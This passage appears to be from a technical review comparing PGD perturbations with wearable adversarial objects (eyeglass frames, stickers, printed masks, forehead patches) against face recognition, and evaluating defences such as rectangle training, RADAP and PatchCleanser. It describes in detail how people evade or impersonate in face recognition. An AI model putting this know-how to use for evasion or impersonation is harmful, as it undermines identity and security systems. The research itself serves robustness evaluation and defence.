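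*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a forehead patch that needs no gradients. The attacker adjusts the patch by querying an ArcFace model. The finished patch fooled a FaceNet model not used in the design more than 86% of the time, far above the 13% that Tong and colleagues' stickers achieved on open-set FaceNet. But in photographs of ten people wearing the patch, it worked better on FaceNet than on the ArcFace model used to design it. Covering the forehead may be enough to confuse FaceNet, and testing a plain patch would show whether it is.

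Results on commercial services are harder to compare because they often come as confidence scores. *Adv-CPG* (2025) generates portraits meant to match a chosen target and tests them on Face++ and Aliyun. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average confidence that the portrait and the target match was about 77.5 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. These scores can't be converted into success rates, because each customer sets the threshold for a match and an average can combine near-certain matches with clear failures.

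### The effect of a different crop

A face recognition system first runs a face detector, crops the photograph around the face and resizes the result. In Tong and colleagues' open-set test, the photographs were aligned before the attack, so even an attacker with no knowledge of the model knew what the recognition network would receive.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks in which the attacker has the right recognition model but the wrong face detector. The study used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, seven detectors, and the same ArcFace model throughout. One of its three attacks was the momentum method, which is close to PGD, run for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255.

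When the attacker and the system used the same detector, the momentum attack hid the person in every photograph. When the system switched to the OpenCV detector, success fell to between 31% and 70%, depending on which detector the attacker had used. Attacks computed with the Dlib, MediaPipe or Centerface detectors also succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time when the system used MTCNN, YOLO or RetinaFace. Switching between detectors that crop faces in a similar way had little effect. For example, an attack computed with MTCNN still succeeded 98% of the time when the system used RetinaFace. Success fell most for LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs on social media, from 100% to 22%.

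Some of that fall comes from the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each detector. LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 to other photographs of the same person when the system used OpenCV, and 66% escaped recognition. When it used Dlib, the similarity was higher, at 0.33, yet 96% escaped, so the system using OpenCV must accept much less similar faces as a match. The choice of detector still had a large effect on the similarities themselves. LowKey lowered the similarity between an altered photograph and its own original to −0.58 when both sides used MTCNN, but only to 0.56 when the system used Dlib.

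The resizing method mattered much less. One exception was the momentum attack computed with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. This attack barely worked, leaving a similarity of at least 0.87 to the original.

An attack loses some strength even when the attacker has the right detector, because the perturbation shifts the area that the detector selects. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered photographs, the new crop overlapped the old one by about 93%. That shift raised the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0.00 for the momentum attack.

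Croft and colleagues address this by averaging the loss over nine versions of the photograph at every step, five with different crops and four with different resizing. Against a system using OpenCV, this raised the momentum attack's success rate from 69% to 89%. However, the random crops came from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the attacker may have used the system's own detector to create the attack. Croft and colleagues didn't test wearable attacks, and it isn't clear whether a change of crop would weaken PGD or a wearable pattern more.

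### Passing as someone else without hiding

Because an open-set system can match one image to both the victim and the attacker, a successful impersonation doesn't always hide the attacker.

*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* measures how often images from seven impersonation attacks also hide the attacker. Each image was computed on one of three models with a budget of 10/255. On the model used to compute them, the images from Labeled Faces in the Wild hid the attacker 52% to 99.8% of the time. On the other two models, the rate was below 10% in 36 of 42 combinations and never above 18.2%.

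This happens because models differ in where an image starts to match the victim and where it stops matching the attacker. An image that crosses both boundaries on the substitute model may only just match the victim on the target model, while still matching the attacker.

The paper's own method starts with an attack that aims at both impersonation and dodging. It then removes the smallest parts of the perturbation, which contribute least, and replaces them with changes that favour dodging. In one test this raised the dodging rate on FaceNet from 18.2% to 36.4%, while the average impersonation rate on unseen models rose from 25.6% to 26.6%.

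Whether an attacker who matches the victim also matches their own record is important in some systems but not others. An attacker only has to match the victim to unlock the victim's phone, but one who matched both could still be caught in a search through a police database.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer experiment would compare success over a range of attack strengths. Researchers could raise PGD's budget from 1/255 upwards and vary the size and colour range of the wearable object. They could then show people the altered photographs and compare the attacks at settings that people find equally suspicious. This would replace the arbitrary match between 8/255 and a full-colour frame with one based on how noticeable the attacks are, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

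The comparison should use the same photographs for every attack, with unaltered copies and copies with a plain frame, plain stickers or a plain mask as controls. The difference in success rate between an adversarial frame and a plain one would measure the effect of the pattern. With about 2,000 photographs, a success rate of 30% would have a sampling error of 2 percentage points.

For white-box attacks, researchers should keep adding steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising. For transfer attacks, they should choose the number of steps using a separate model, since extra steps can reduce transfer. An attacker without knowledge of the target model should use a different face detector and an ensemble with no models that are closely related to the target or share its starting weights.

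To separate the effects of architecture and training, the target models should differ in only one respect at a time. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) does part of this by testing transfer to models that share the IResNet50 architecture but use different training losses. A full experiment would also train each architecture from scratch on each dataset several times, and record whether the system matches each altered image to the victim, the attacker or both.

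## PGD and wearable attacks compared when one pattern must serve many faces

The success rates so far are for patterns computed separately for each photograph. A universal attack uses one pattern for many faces, so someone could print a thousand identical masks or alter a whole album without running the attack on each picture. Wang and colleagues expect universal patterns to be harder to compute and to succeed less often. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, switching to a universal pattern reduced PGD's success rate far more than the face mask's.

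### The first universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for ordinary image classifiers. They looked for one perturbation *v* that stays within a budget ξ and changes the classifier's answer $\hat{k}(x)$ on at least a share 1 − δ of natural images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

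Their algorithm starts with *v* at zero and goes through a set of images one at a time:

1. Add *v* to the next image. If the answer changes, move on to the following image.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that does change the answer, and add it to *v*.
3. Project *v* back into the budget.
4. At the end of each pass, stop if *v* fools the desired share of the images. Otherwise, start another pass.

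"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests of patterns that change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each pattern was computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 50,000 others. A single pattern changed the network's answer on 78% to 94% of the new photographs, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per category, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The pattern for VGG-19 also fooled five other networks 54% to 74% of the time.

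Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to different images being vulnerable in similar directions. They computed the smallest fooling change for each of many images and found that most of these changes lie in a small subspace. On one network, a random pattern fooled 10% of images, a random pattern drawn from 100 of the shared directions fooled 38%, and the computed pattern of the same length fooled 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) that small universal perturbations exist if the classifier's decision boundary curves the same way along shared directions.

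### Raising the loss on the hardest face

Tong and colleagues didn't adopt this algorithm. It handles one image at a time, which is slow, and it looks for the smallest change, which doesn't suit wearable attacks. They wrote the problem for a batch of *N* faces as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \min_{i=1,\dots,N}\; L(x_i + M\delta,\; y_i)$$

At each step, the attacker adds the current pattern to all *N* faces and computes the loss on each. The face with the lowest loss is the hardest to fool, so the attacker takes a sign step, with momentum, to raise the loss on that face. A different face may be the hardest at the next step.

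The more common goal is to raise the average loss, which can lead to a different pattern. Suppose an attacker wants to fool a system on three faces. The system chooses between only two names, so it makes a mistake exactly when the loss on a face exceeds 0.69.

| Pattern | Losses on the three faces | Average | Lowest | Faces fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 4.0, 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3 |
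| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An attacker who raises the average chooses A and misses one face. Tong and colleagues' attacker chooses B and fools the system on all three, but if B doesn't exist, the attacker chooses C over A and fools the system on none. Their method therefore suits an attacker who needs to succeed on every face in the batch. If even one face can't be fooled, the method can have a low attack success rate, which counts faces separately. A batch of 20 is more likely to contain such a face than a batch of 5.

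### Batches of up to 20 faces

The batches come from the same 100 test photographs as before, and the attacker evidently had full knowledge of the model. The table gives dodging rates on closed-set systems, in per cent.

| Model | Attack | 1 face | 5 faces | 10 faces | 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | PGD | 94 | 86 | 31 | 15 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 99 | 91 | 52 | 23 |
| | Stickers | 98 | 66 | 34 | 9 |
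| | Face mask | 100 | 100 | 88 | 56 |
| FaceNet | PGD | 100 | 100 | 80 | 21 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| | Stickers | 100 | 100 | 98 | 61 |
| | Face mask | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| ArcFace18 | PGD | 100 | 100 | 64 | 8 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 100 | 96 | 44 | 8 |
| | Stickers | 100 | 56 | 9 | 0 |
| | Face mask | 99 | 92 | 90 | 67 |
| ArcFace50 | PGD | 100 | 80 | 37 | 5 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 99 | 81 | 38 | 7 |
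| | Stickers | 91 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| | Face mask | 99 | 98 | 81 | 72 |
| ArcFace101 | PGD | 96 | 91 | 24 | 3 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 98 | 71 | 19 | 2 |
| | Stickers | 93 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| | Face mask | 99 | 92 | 90 | 67 |

PGD scores 80% or more on every model with 5 faces, but only 3% to 21% with 20. With 20 faces, the face mask still scores 56% to 91%, but the other two wearable attacks do little better than PGD. PGD beats the stickers on four of the five models and roughly matches the eyeglass frame on all three ArcFace networks. These results therefore support the face mask in particular, and give much weaker support to wearable attacks in general.

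The face-mask rows for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical in all four columns, which may be a copying error. If so, the ArcFace101 row is more likely to be correct, because the shared first entry matches the rate for ArcFace101 in Tong and colleagues' earlier experiment, not the rate for ArcFace18. The figures for 20 faces come from only five patterns each, so the result for one batch could change a rate by up to 20 points.

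On open-set systems, every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on single faces. The rates for larger batches were:

| Model | Attack | 5 faces | 10 faces | 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | PGD | 89 | 81 | 53 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Stickers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Face mask | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FaceNet | PGD | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 100 | 100 | 100 |
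| | Stickers | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| | Face mask | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| ArcFace18 | PGD | 96 | 79 | 46 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 86 | 70 | 67 |
| | Stickers | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| | Face mask | 98 | 93 | 92 |
| ArcFace50 | PGD | 91 | 75 | 47 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 78 | 67 | 62 |
| | Stickers | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | Face mask | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| ArcFace101 | PGD | 68 | 68 | 41 |
| | Eyeglass frame | 85 | 73 | 65 |
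| | Stickers | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| | Face mask | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 20 faces, the wearable attacks as a group beat PGD, apart from one strange entry. The stickers' success rate on ArcFace50 drops from 100% with 10 faces to 0% with 20, while it stays at 97% or more on the two neighbouring ArcFace networks. The 0% seems more likely to be a misprint or a failed run than a real effect.

PGD's 2% on FaceNet is also suspicious, because PGD images computed on a second FaceNet model fooled this one 94% of the time. Both entries are best treated as missing data.

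The most important limit of both tables is that Tong and colleagues tested each pattern only on the faces they had used to compute it. The rates therefore measure how many of those faces one pattern works on, and it might not work at all on the face of a sixth or twenty-first person.

### Why a faint pattern is hard to share

Tong and colleagues don't test an explanation for PGD's collapse, so this one is inference. PGD follows the gradient of one photograph, and another photograph's gradient may point in a different direction. Suppose the entries of *N* faces' gradients behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and the attacker follows the sign of the gradients' sum. Then each face's estimated rise in loss is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the rise from an individual attack. With 20 faces, this is 22%, so a shared pattern at 8/255 would raise each face's loss about as much as an individual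 pattern at 1.8/255.

That is close to the median change of 1.06 to 1.78 levels that Yang and colleagues used to fool ordinary open-set models. This suggests that a shared pattern should work on roughly half the faces or somewhat more, and PGD's success rates on four of the five open-set models are 41% to 53%. The agreement is partly luck, because the two studies use different thresholds and attacks.

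The same arithmetic reduces a full-range eyeglass frame to about 57/255. Sharif and colleagues found that 31/255 was too little for a reliable individual attack with a frame, but 120/255 was enough. So a wide range of colours does not guarantee that one pattern can serve many faces, which fits the frame's poor results on closed-set ArcFace.

The face mask's coarse grid probably helps here, as it may in transfer attacks, because broad patches of colour over the nose and mouth may affect different faces in similar ways. Area is again a weaker explanation, since the stickers failed completely on three closed-set models. Testing stickers with a coarse grid, or a face mask with a separate colour for each pixel, would distinguish the two explanations.

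The number of steps may also explain part of the gap. If Tong and colleagues kept their usual settings, PGD had 40 steps and the wearable attacks had 200. Each step targets one face, so with a batch of 20 faces, PGD would average two steps per face and the wearable attacks ten. Momentum carries some of the earlier steps forward, but two steps per face is very few.

### Faint patterns on new photographs

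Other results suggest that a better algorithm would help PGD. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, studied faint patterns that people could add to their own photographs to avoid recognition. They used sign steps and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, as in PGD, but increased the sum of the embedding distances instead of focusing on the hardest face. They computed each pattern on one of three substitute models and tested it on six others, using new photographs of the same people. The system searched for each person among at least 10,000 photographs of others, and the attack succeeded if the closest match was a stranger.

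The table shows success rates averaged over all 18 combinations of models. There were 500 people in each collection.

| Pattern | Ordinary people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| One for all 500 people | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| One per person, same method | 68.8% | 51.4% |
| One per person, best method | 74.8% | 58.9% |

Across the 18 combinations, the single pattern for 500 people succeeded 24% to 64% of the time. In Tong and colleagues' closed-set test, PGD succeeded 3% to 21% of the time with a pattern for only 20 faces, even though it had full knowledge of the model and was tested on the same photographs used to compute the pattern. The rates aren't directly comparable, because searching among thousands of strangers gives the system more chances to make a mistake. Still, Tong and colleagues' figures aren't enough to conclude that a faint pattern can't serve many faces.

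Reusing a pattern can weaken the attack, because if the system's stored photograph carries the same pattern as the new one, the pattern itself makes the two look alike. In that case, the success rate of Zhong and Deng's best method fell from 57–87% to 9–25%.

### A printed mask on other people's faces

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, tested a wearable pattern on people whose faces had played no part in computing it. At each step, their attacker takes a random batch of photographs and fits the mask to each face with a 3D reconstruction. Random shifts, rotations and changes of lighting imitate real use. The attacker then adjusts the pattern *p* to reduce

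$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\cos\big(f(x_p),\,e\big)+1}{2}\right] + 0.1\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

where $x_p$ is a photograph with the mask on, *e* is the person's stored embedding and TV is the total variation, which keeps the colours smooth. This lowers the average similarity over many people, so a single stubborn face can't take over the attack.

Zolfi and colleagues computed the pattern from 500 photographs of 100 people and tested it digitally on 200 other people. On a 100-layer ArcFace network, the average similarity to the stored embedding fell from about 0.7 without a mask to about 0.1 with the pattern. Patterns tailored to each person lowered the similarity by only about 0.1 more. The shared pattern worked as well on people from two other collections, with averages of 0.128 and 0.114. On ArcFace networks of other depths, which the attacker hadn't used, the averages were 0.168 to 0.282.

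The researchers then printed the pattern on fabric and on paper. Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked down a corridor towards a security camera seven times, wearing a different mask or no mask each time. The face recognition system used the same 100-layer ArcFace network, with a threshold at which it falsely accepts 1% of strangers.

| Worn | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
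|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Print of a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Print of a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.6% |

A person counted as identified if the system recognised them in seven of any ten consecutive frames. The system identified one of the 30 people when they wore the fabric mask, which Zolfi and colleagues report as 3.34%, and at least 25 of the 30 (83.34%) in every control condition. The 95% interval for the fabric mask is about 1% to 17%, so the difference from the controls is too large to be chance.

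The controls also separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the face. When Zolfi and colleagues digitally replaced the adversarial mask in the video frames with a plain blue one, recognition rose from 5.7% to 57.3%, about the same as with a real blue mask. The computed pattern resembled the lower half of a man's face, even when all the training photographs showed women. This resemblance may explain why ordinary prints of faces also confused the system, though much less.

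The trial took place in one corridor, and the attacker had access to the system's recognition network. When Zolfi and colleagues ran the recorded faces through other networks, the mask had a similar effect. The trial shows that a wearable pattern can work on new people, but it doesn't show that a faint pattern would fail, because they didn't compare the mask with PGD.

### The forehead patch

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* also calls its forehead patch universal. The attacker starts with a blank patch and tries about 32 random soft-edged ovals in each round, keeping the one that lowers the similarity score most. The search periodically restarts from a blank patch and saves the best result. The patch must be grey and symmetrical, and removing either restriction made it less effective on ArcFace.

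However, the score in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* comes from two photographs of a single person, and the paper doesn't make clear whether one patch then served everybody in the tests. It is therefore weaker evidence of universality than the mask trial. Its digital tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild do include useful controls:

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
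|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On FaceNet, covering the forehead with grey achieved little of the computed patch's success, but covering it with another person's skin achieved a good deal of it. On ArcFace, only the computed patch worked.

In one-minute videos of the ten wearers, indoors and outdoors, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The paper reports no video results for a plain patch, and its list of limitations describes the trial as indoor only, despite the outdoor videos. It also states that people would notice the patch.

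An attacker can use a lamp instead of an object worn on the face. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), the attacker lights every face with the same colours, with a success rate of up to 87%. The study does not establish whether these colours also work on other models.

### Impersonation with one pattern

All the attacks above are dodging attacks. Tong and colleagues describe effective universal impersonation as an open problem. It would require one pattern that makes any wearer pass as a chosen victim. Even making one pattern work across several photographs of a single attacker is difficult. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) tested impersonation among 100 people from the VGGFace collection. As more of the attacker's photographs had to share a perturbation, the success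 rate fell steadily and the perturbation became easier to see.

Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, looked for one altered photograph that a system would accept as many different people. They limited the change to 10/255 and reduced the photograph's average distance to random batches of faces. Someone could enrol such a photograph under their own name, and other people could then pass as them. The table gives the share of people in Labeled Faces in the Wild whom the photograph matched. The attacker had not used any of these people to make the photograph.

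| Model | Unaltered photograph | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 6.6% | 77% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 6.7% | 57% | 58% |
| VGG | 6.3% | 15% | 34% |
| InsightFace | 5.7% | 20% | 25% |

The rates were almost the same for the people whose faces the attacker had used, so the method generalises well to other people. But the thresholds were lenient enough that an unaltered photograph matched about 6% of strangers, compared with 0.1% at the threshold Tong and colleagues chose. A stricter system would accept fewer of the altered photographs too. The altered photographs also transferred poorly to other models. At best, those computed on InsightFace matched 10% of people on SphereFace, where unaltered photographs already matched 7% to 11%.

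## Whether training against PGD protects against wearable attacks

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adversarial training on PGD examples made a face classifier far more robust to PGD. It gave limited protection against eyeglass frames and made the classifier more vulnerable to small patches.

### A face classifier trained on PGD examples

The classifier was a version of VGGFace that recognised ten people, with 98.94% accuracy on 470 test photographs. Wu and colleagues trained it against PGD in two ways. Plain adversarial training used a fixed budget of 4/255 or 8/255. It made no progress at 16/255. *Curriculum* training started at 4/255 and doubled the budget in stages, up to 32/255. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

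| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.94% | 44.04% | 1.70% | 0% | 0% |
| Curriculum up to 4/255 | 97.45% | 94.68% | 85.74% | 46.60% | 5.11% |
| Curriculum up to 8/255 | 96.17% | 93.19% | 88.94% | 69.36% | 9.57% |
| Curriculum up to 16/255 | 90.64% | 88.08% | 83.83% | 73.62% | 35.96% |
| Curriculum up to 32/255 | 80.85% | 76.17% | 74.04% | 63.82% | 43.62% |

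Curriculum training with perturbations up to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points and raised accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 69.36%. True robustness is probably lower, because 20 PGD steps may be too few. At 16/255, the same model had 31.49% accuracy against seven-step PGD and 9.57% against 20-step PGD.

Wu and colleagues then simulated Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frame, with up to 300 steps per attack. Plain training at 8/255 gave the best protection, but accuracy still fell below 40% under strong attacks. Without an attack, accuracy was below 70%, at least 29 points lower than the original classifier's. If both figures are close to those limits, the frame caused errors on about four in ten of the faces that the model had first recognised. The training therefore gave some protection, since the frame fooled Sharif and colleagues' undefended models on every photograph.

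The curriculum models recognised more unaltered faces than the plain model but were much less robust to the glasses frame. Accuracy under PGD gave the wrong ranking for robustness to the frame. The curriculum model trained up to 16/255 scored 73.62% under PGD at 8/255. The plain model is very unlikely to have matched that, since its clean accuracy was below 70%, but it was more robust to the glasses.

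Wu and colleagues also tested *randomised smoothing*, in which the system adds random noise to 1,000 copies of a photograph and takes the most common answer. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3, accuracy was 82.98% with the strongest noise and 3.19% for the undefended model. Fairly weak frame attacks reduced the smoothed models' accuracy to below 20%, and strong ones often reduced it to nearly zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in the frame by 0.5 produces a change whose ℓ2 length is more than 16 times the PGD budget.

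### Whether the task is too hard or the attack too different

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for these failures. Resisting small changes anywhere in an image may be too hard for a network to learn, or the attack used in training may differ too much from the one used in testing. They favour the second, because the defended models did well against the kinds of attack they were trained to resist. If the task had been too hard to learn, the models should also have failed against PGD.

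This argument works for small budgets, but the difficulty of training matters again at budgets large enough to include the frame. At budgets well below that level, plain training failed at 16/255, and curriculum training up to 32/255 reduced clean accuracy by 18 points. Raising the budget therefore can't make ordinary PGD training a defence against glasses. The training attack has to allow large changes in a small area.

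### Training with a rectangle

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose adversarial training with their rectangle attack, which moves a plain grey rectangle around the image to find the most damaging position, then runs PGD within the rectangle there. For each training photograph, they tried positions five pixels apart and ran either 30 PGD steps of size 8 or 50 steps of size 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a limit on pixel changes of half the pixel range.

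The rectangles measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the image. The search is slow because a 100-by-50 rectangle fits in about 875 positions, and each position needs a forward pass through the network. A faster version computes the gradient once, adds up its squared entries within each possible rectangle, and tests only the 30 positions with the highest totals, but it gave slightly less protection.

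Rectangle training protected against the eyeglass frame much better than PGD training or smoothing did, although the defender never used a frame in training. Tong and colleagues reported an 80% improvement in robustness. The rectangle's proportions made little difference as long as PGD took enough steps inside it. Rectangle training also protected against heart-shaped and triangular patterns.

In another test, the attacker used 27 photographs to compute a square patch meant to make any face look like a chosen person's, then placed it at a random position and angle. The table compares accuracy under this attack with accuracy under PGD, but the patch columns come from a different set of photographs.

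| Training | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Patch, 5% of image | Patch, 10% | Patch, 20% | Patch, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.70% | 0% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Curriculum PGD up to 16/255 | 83.83% | 73.62% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Rectangle, 100 by 50 | 1.06% | 0% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 81.24% | 24.19% |

Each kind of training protected well against its own kind of attack but poorly or not at all against the other. Rectangle training left the model as vulnerable to PGD as before. PGD training lowered accuracy against the smallest patch, from 81% for the ordinary model to between 22% and 57% for the study's eight PGD-trained models. It helped against the largest patches, but accuracy remained low.

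The model trained with rectangles withstood patches up to about twice the area of the training rectangle, but it failed on most photographs when the patch covered a quarter of the image.

Rectangle training also worked outside face recognition. In a test on 40 stop signs with simulated adversarial stickers, 1,000 attack steps reduced accuracy to 25% for an ordinary model, 42.5% for the best PGD-trained model and 62.5% for the best smoothed model. A rectangle-trained model was still 90.5% accurate. Smoothing beat PGD training here but did worse on faces with glasses, so neither is reliably the better substitute.

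### The same defence on other networks

Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, two of the three inventors of rectangle training, later helped show its limits in *FACESEC*. Tong and colleagues used rectangle training to retrain their five closed-set networks, then ran dodging attacks with simulated eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks. The face-mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five networks.

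On VGGFace, the original target of the defence, accuracy stayed above 70% against frames and stickers but not against the mask. The mask's size is a plausible reason, because it covers about 26% of the image before the program fits it to the face, and Wu and colleagues' patch results collapsed between 20% and 25% coverage.

FaceNet doesn't fit that explanation. Rectangle training reduced the mask's success rate there from 100% to 24%, but helped much less against frames and stickers, which are smaller. With 100 photographs, the 95% interval for the mask is about 17% to 33%, so the improvement isn't chance. Perhaps the training rectangles often covered the mouth and nose, which would have taught the network to rely on the eyes. Checking where the rectangles landed would test this. It would also be worth attacking FaceNet with more steps and restarts, in case training made the mask's gradients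 less useful without making the network equally robust.

These results mean that a defense's success against one object on one network is weak evidence that it will work against another object or on another network. A tester who used only frames would have approved the retrained VGGFace, and one who used only masks would have approved the retrained FaceNet.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran a second, harsher re-test in *RADAP*. They tried several defences on MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, which they trained to recognise 100 people. The attacker adapted the attack to the defence and ran 100 steps of PGD inside each object, with changes limited to 0.3 of the pixel range. The figures are accuracies under dodging attacks.

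| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.43% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Rectangle training | 80.07% | 3.15% | 24.58% | 1.20% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% |
| RADAP, detector only | 94.00% | 16.45% | 71.90% | 4.61% |
| RADAP, full version | 94.01% | 82.85% | 91.15% | 81.81% |

Rectangle training failed even against glasses, although it had first succeeded against them. The smaller network and the larger number of people may have made the task harder.

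PatchCleanser is a *certified* defence, meaning it can prove for some photographs that no patch up to a chosen size will change the answer. It classifies many copies of a photograph, each with a different area blanked out, and compares the answers in two rounds. The proof requires one blanked area to cover the whole patch. Glasses stretch across the face and a respirator covers much of it, so blanking out either one removes much of what the network needs. Liu and colleagues also observe that PatchCleanser handles small patches but performs poorly on large or intricate ones.

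### Defences that find the object or look again

RADAP uses a second network to find the adversarial object and blank it out. The face network's training includes photographs with irregular holes, so that it can recognise a face from what remains. The detector is also vulnerable, and accuracy against glasses fell from 91.39% to 16.45% when the attacker targeted both networks. The full version therefore divides the detector's output into an 8-by-8 grid and blanks out a whole cell of 196 pixels if the detector marks more than 14 of them. An attacker must then hide nearly every pixel of the object from the detector.

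With this rule, adapting the attack lowered accuracy against glasses only from 84.72% to 82.85%. The small drop may reflect real robustness, but the attack may also have been weak because the rule is a sudden threshold, a common cause of useless gradients. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth substitute for the detector's threshold but not for the grid's. An attack with substitutes for both would be a more convincing test. They also tested RADAP on open-set systems, where the full version recognised 73% to 98% of matching pairs with adversarial glasses at a false accept rate of 0.001, but their adaptive tests covered only closed-set systems.

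Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, let the system move its camera. After each view, one part of the system updates its estimate of the person's identity and another chooses the next angle, for up to 16 steps. They tested this on simulated 3D heads with adversarial patches covering 8% of the image. Under the strongest of their adaptive attacks, impersonation succeeded 7.37% of the time and dodging 14.43%, compared with 100% for an undefended ArcFace model.

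Extra views alone weren't enough. When the camera moved at random and the system simply combined the views, an attack designed to work from different angles still succeeded 76.77% of the time. Most of the reduction in attack success came from learning how to move the camera and combine the views.

Yang and colleagues report success rates of about 96% against rectangle training, but they trained that model with only ten PGD steps of 2/255, so the colours in the rectangle could change by at most 20/255. Wu and colleagues allowed half the pixel range, so the result is weak evidence about rectangle training as they used it. The moving camera also doesn't help a service that receives a single uploaded photograph.

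### Defending against both kinds of attack

Neither RADAP nor the moving camera was tested against standard PGD over the whole image. Kilany and Mahfouz stress that a defender may not know the type of attack in advance, so a face verification system needs a defence that works across types. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests its defence against several attacks, including forehead stickers. This range is broader than in most tests but still includes only one wearable object. The paper also points out that someone who only wants to dodge recognition can wear an ordinary mask or hat.

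Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained object detectors, which locate people and things in a picture, on both kinds of attack together. They placed a patch at random on each object, kept the half where the gradient was largest, and added a perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image. Training on patches alone gave poor protection against adversarial clothing, which covers a larger area, and doubling the patch's area made the detector less robust. Combined training worked much better. Against one kind of adversarial clothing, it reached an average precision, a standard score for detectors, of 60.2%, which was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence.

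Li and colleagues also found that training on faint perturbations helps detectors resist patches, whereas the same kind of training made Wu and colleagues' face classifier worse at resisting small patches. The tasks and networks differ, so PBCAT shows that combined training can work, but not that it would work for faces.

Another defense is to clean the image first. *DiffPAD* (2024) uses an image generator to find a patch and fill in the area behind it. Against PGD and other whole-image attacks on general classifiers, it reached about 80% of the robust accuracy of DiffPure, a cleaning method designed for such attacks, and took about 30% as long. Both methods, like the earlier PixelDefend, need careful testing against adaptive attacks.

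Certificates have so far covered the two kinds of attack separately. The certified face model in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* covers small perturbations of the whole image, not patches. Work on patch certificates continues in *CertMask* (2025), *MRCert* (2026) and *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026). But Li and colleagues judged in 2025 that certified methods worked only for very small perturbations and were slow to run. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) presents a defence against patches and natural image noise, and leaves adversarial perturbations and a universal defence to future work.

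A decisive experiment would train the same face network in four ways: normally, on whole-image PGD, on rectangles, and on both attacks together. It would test each version against PGD at several budgets and against frames, stickers and masks not used in its training. The attacker would need full knowledge of the defence, and plain objects would serve as controls. Several training runs of each version would show whether an exception like FaceNet's is repeatable.

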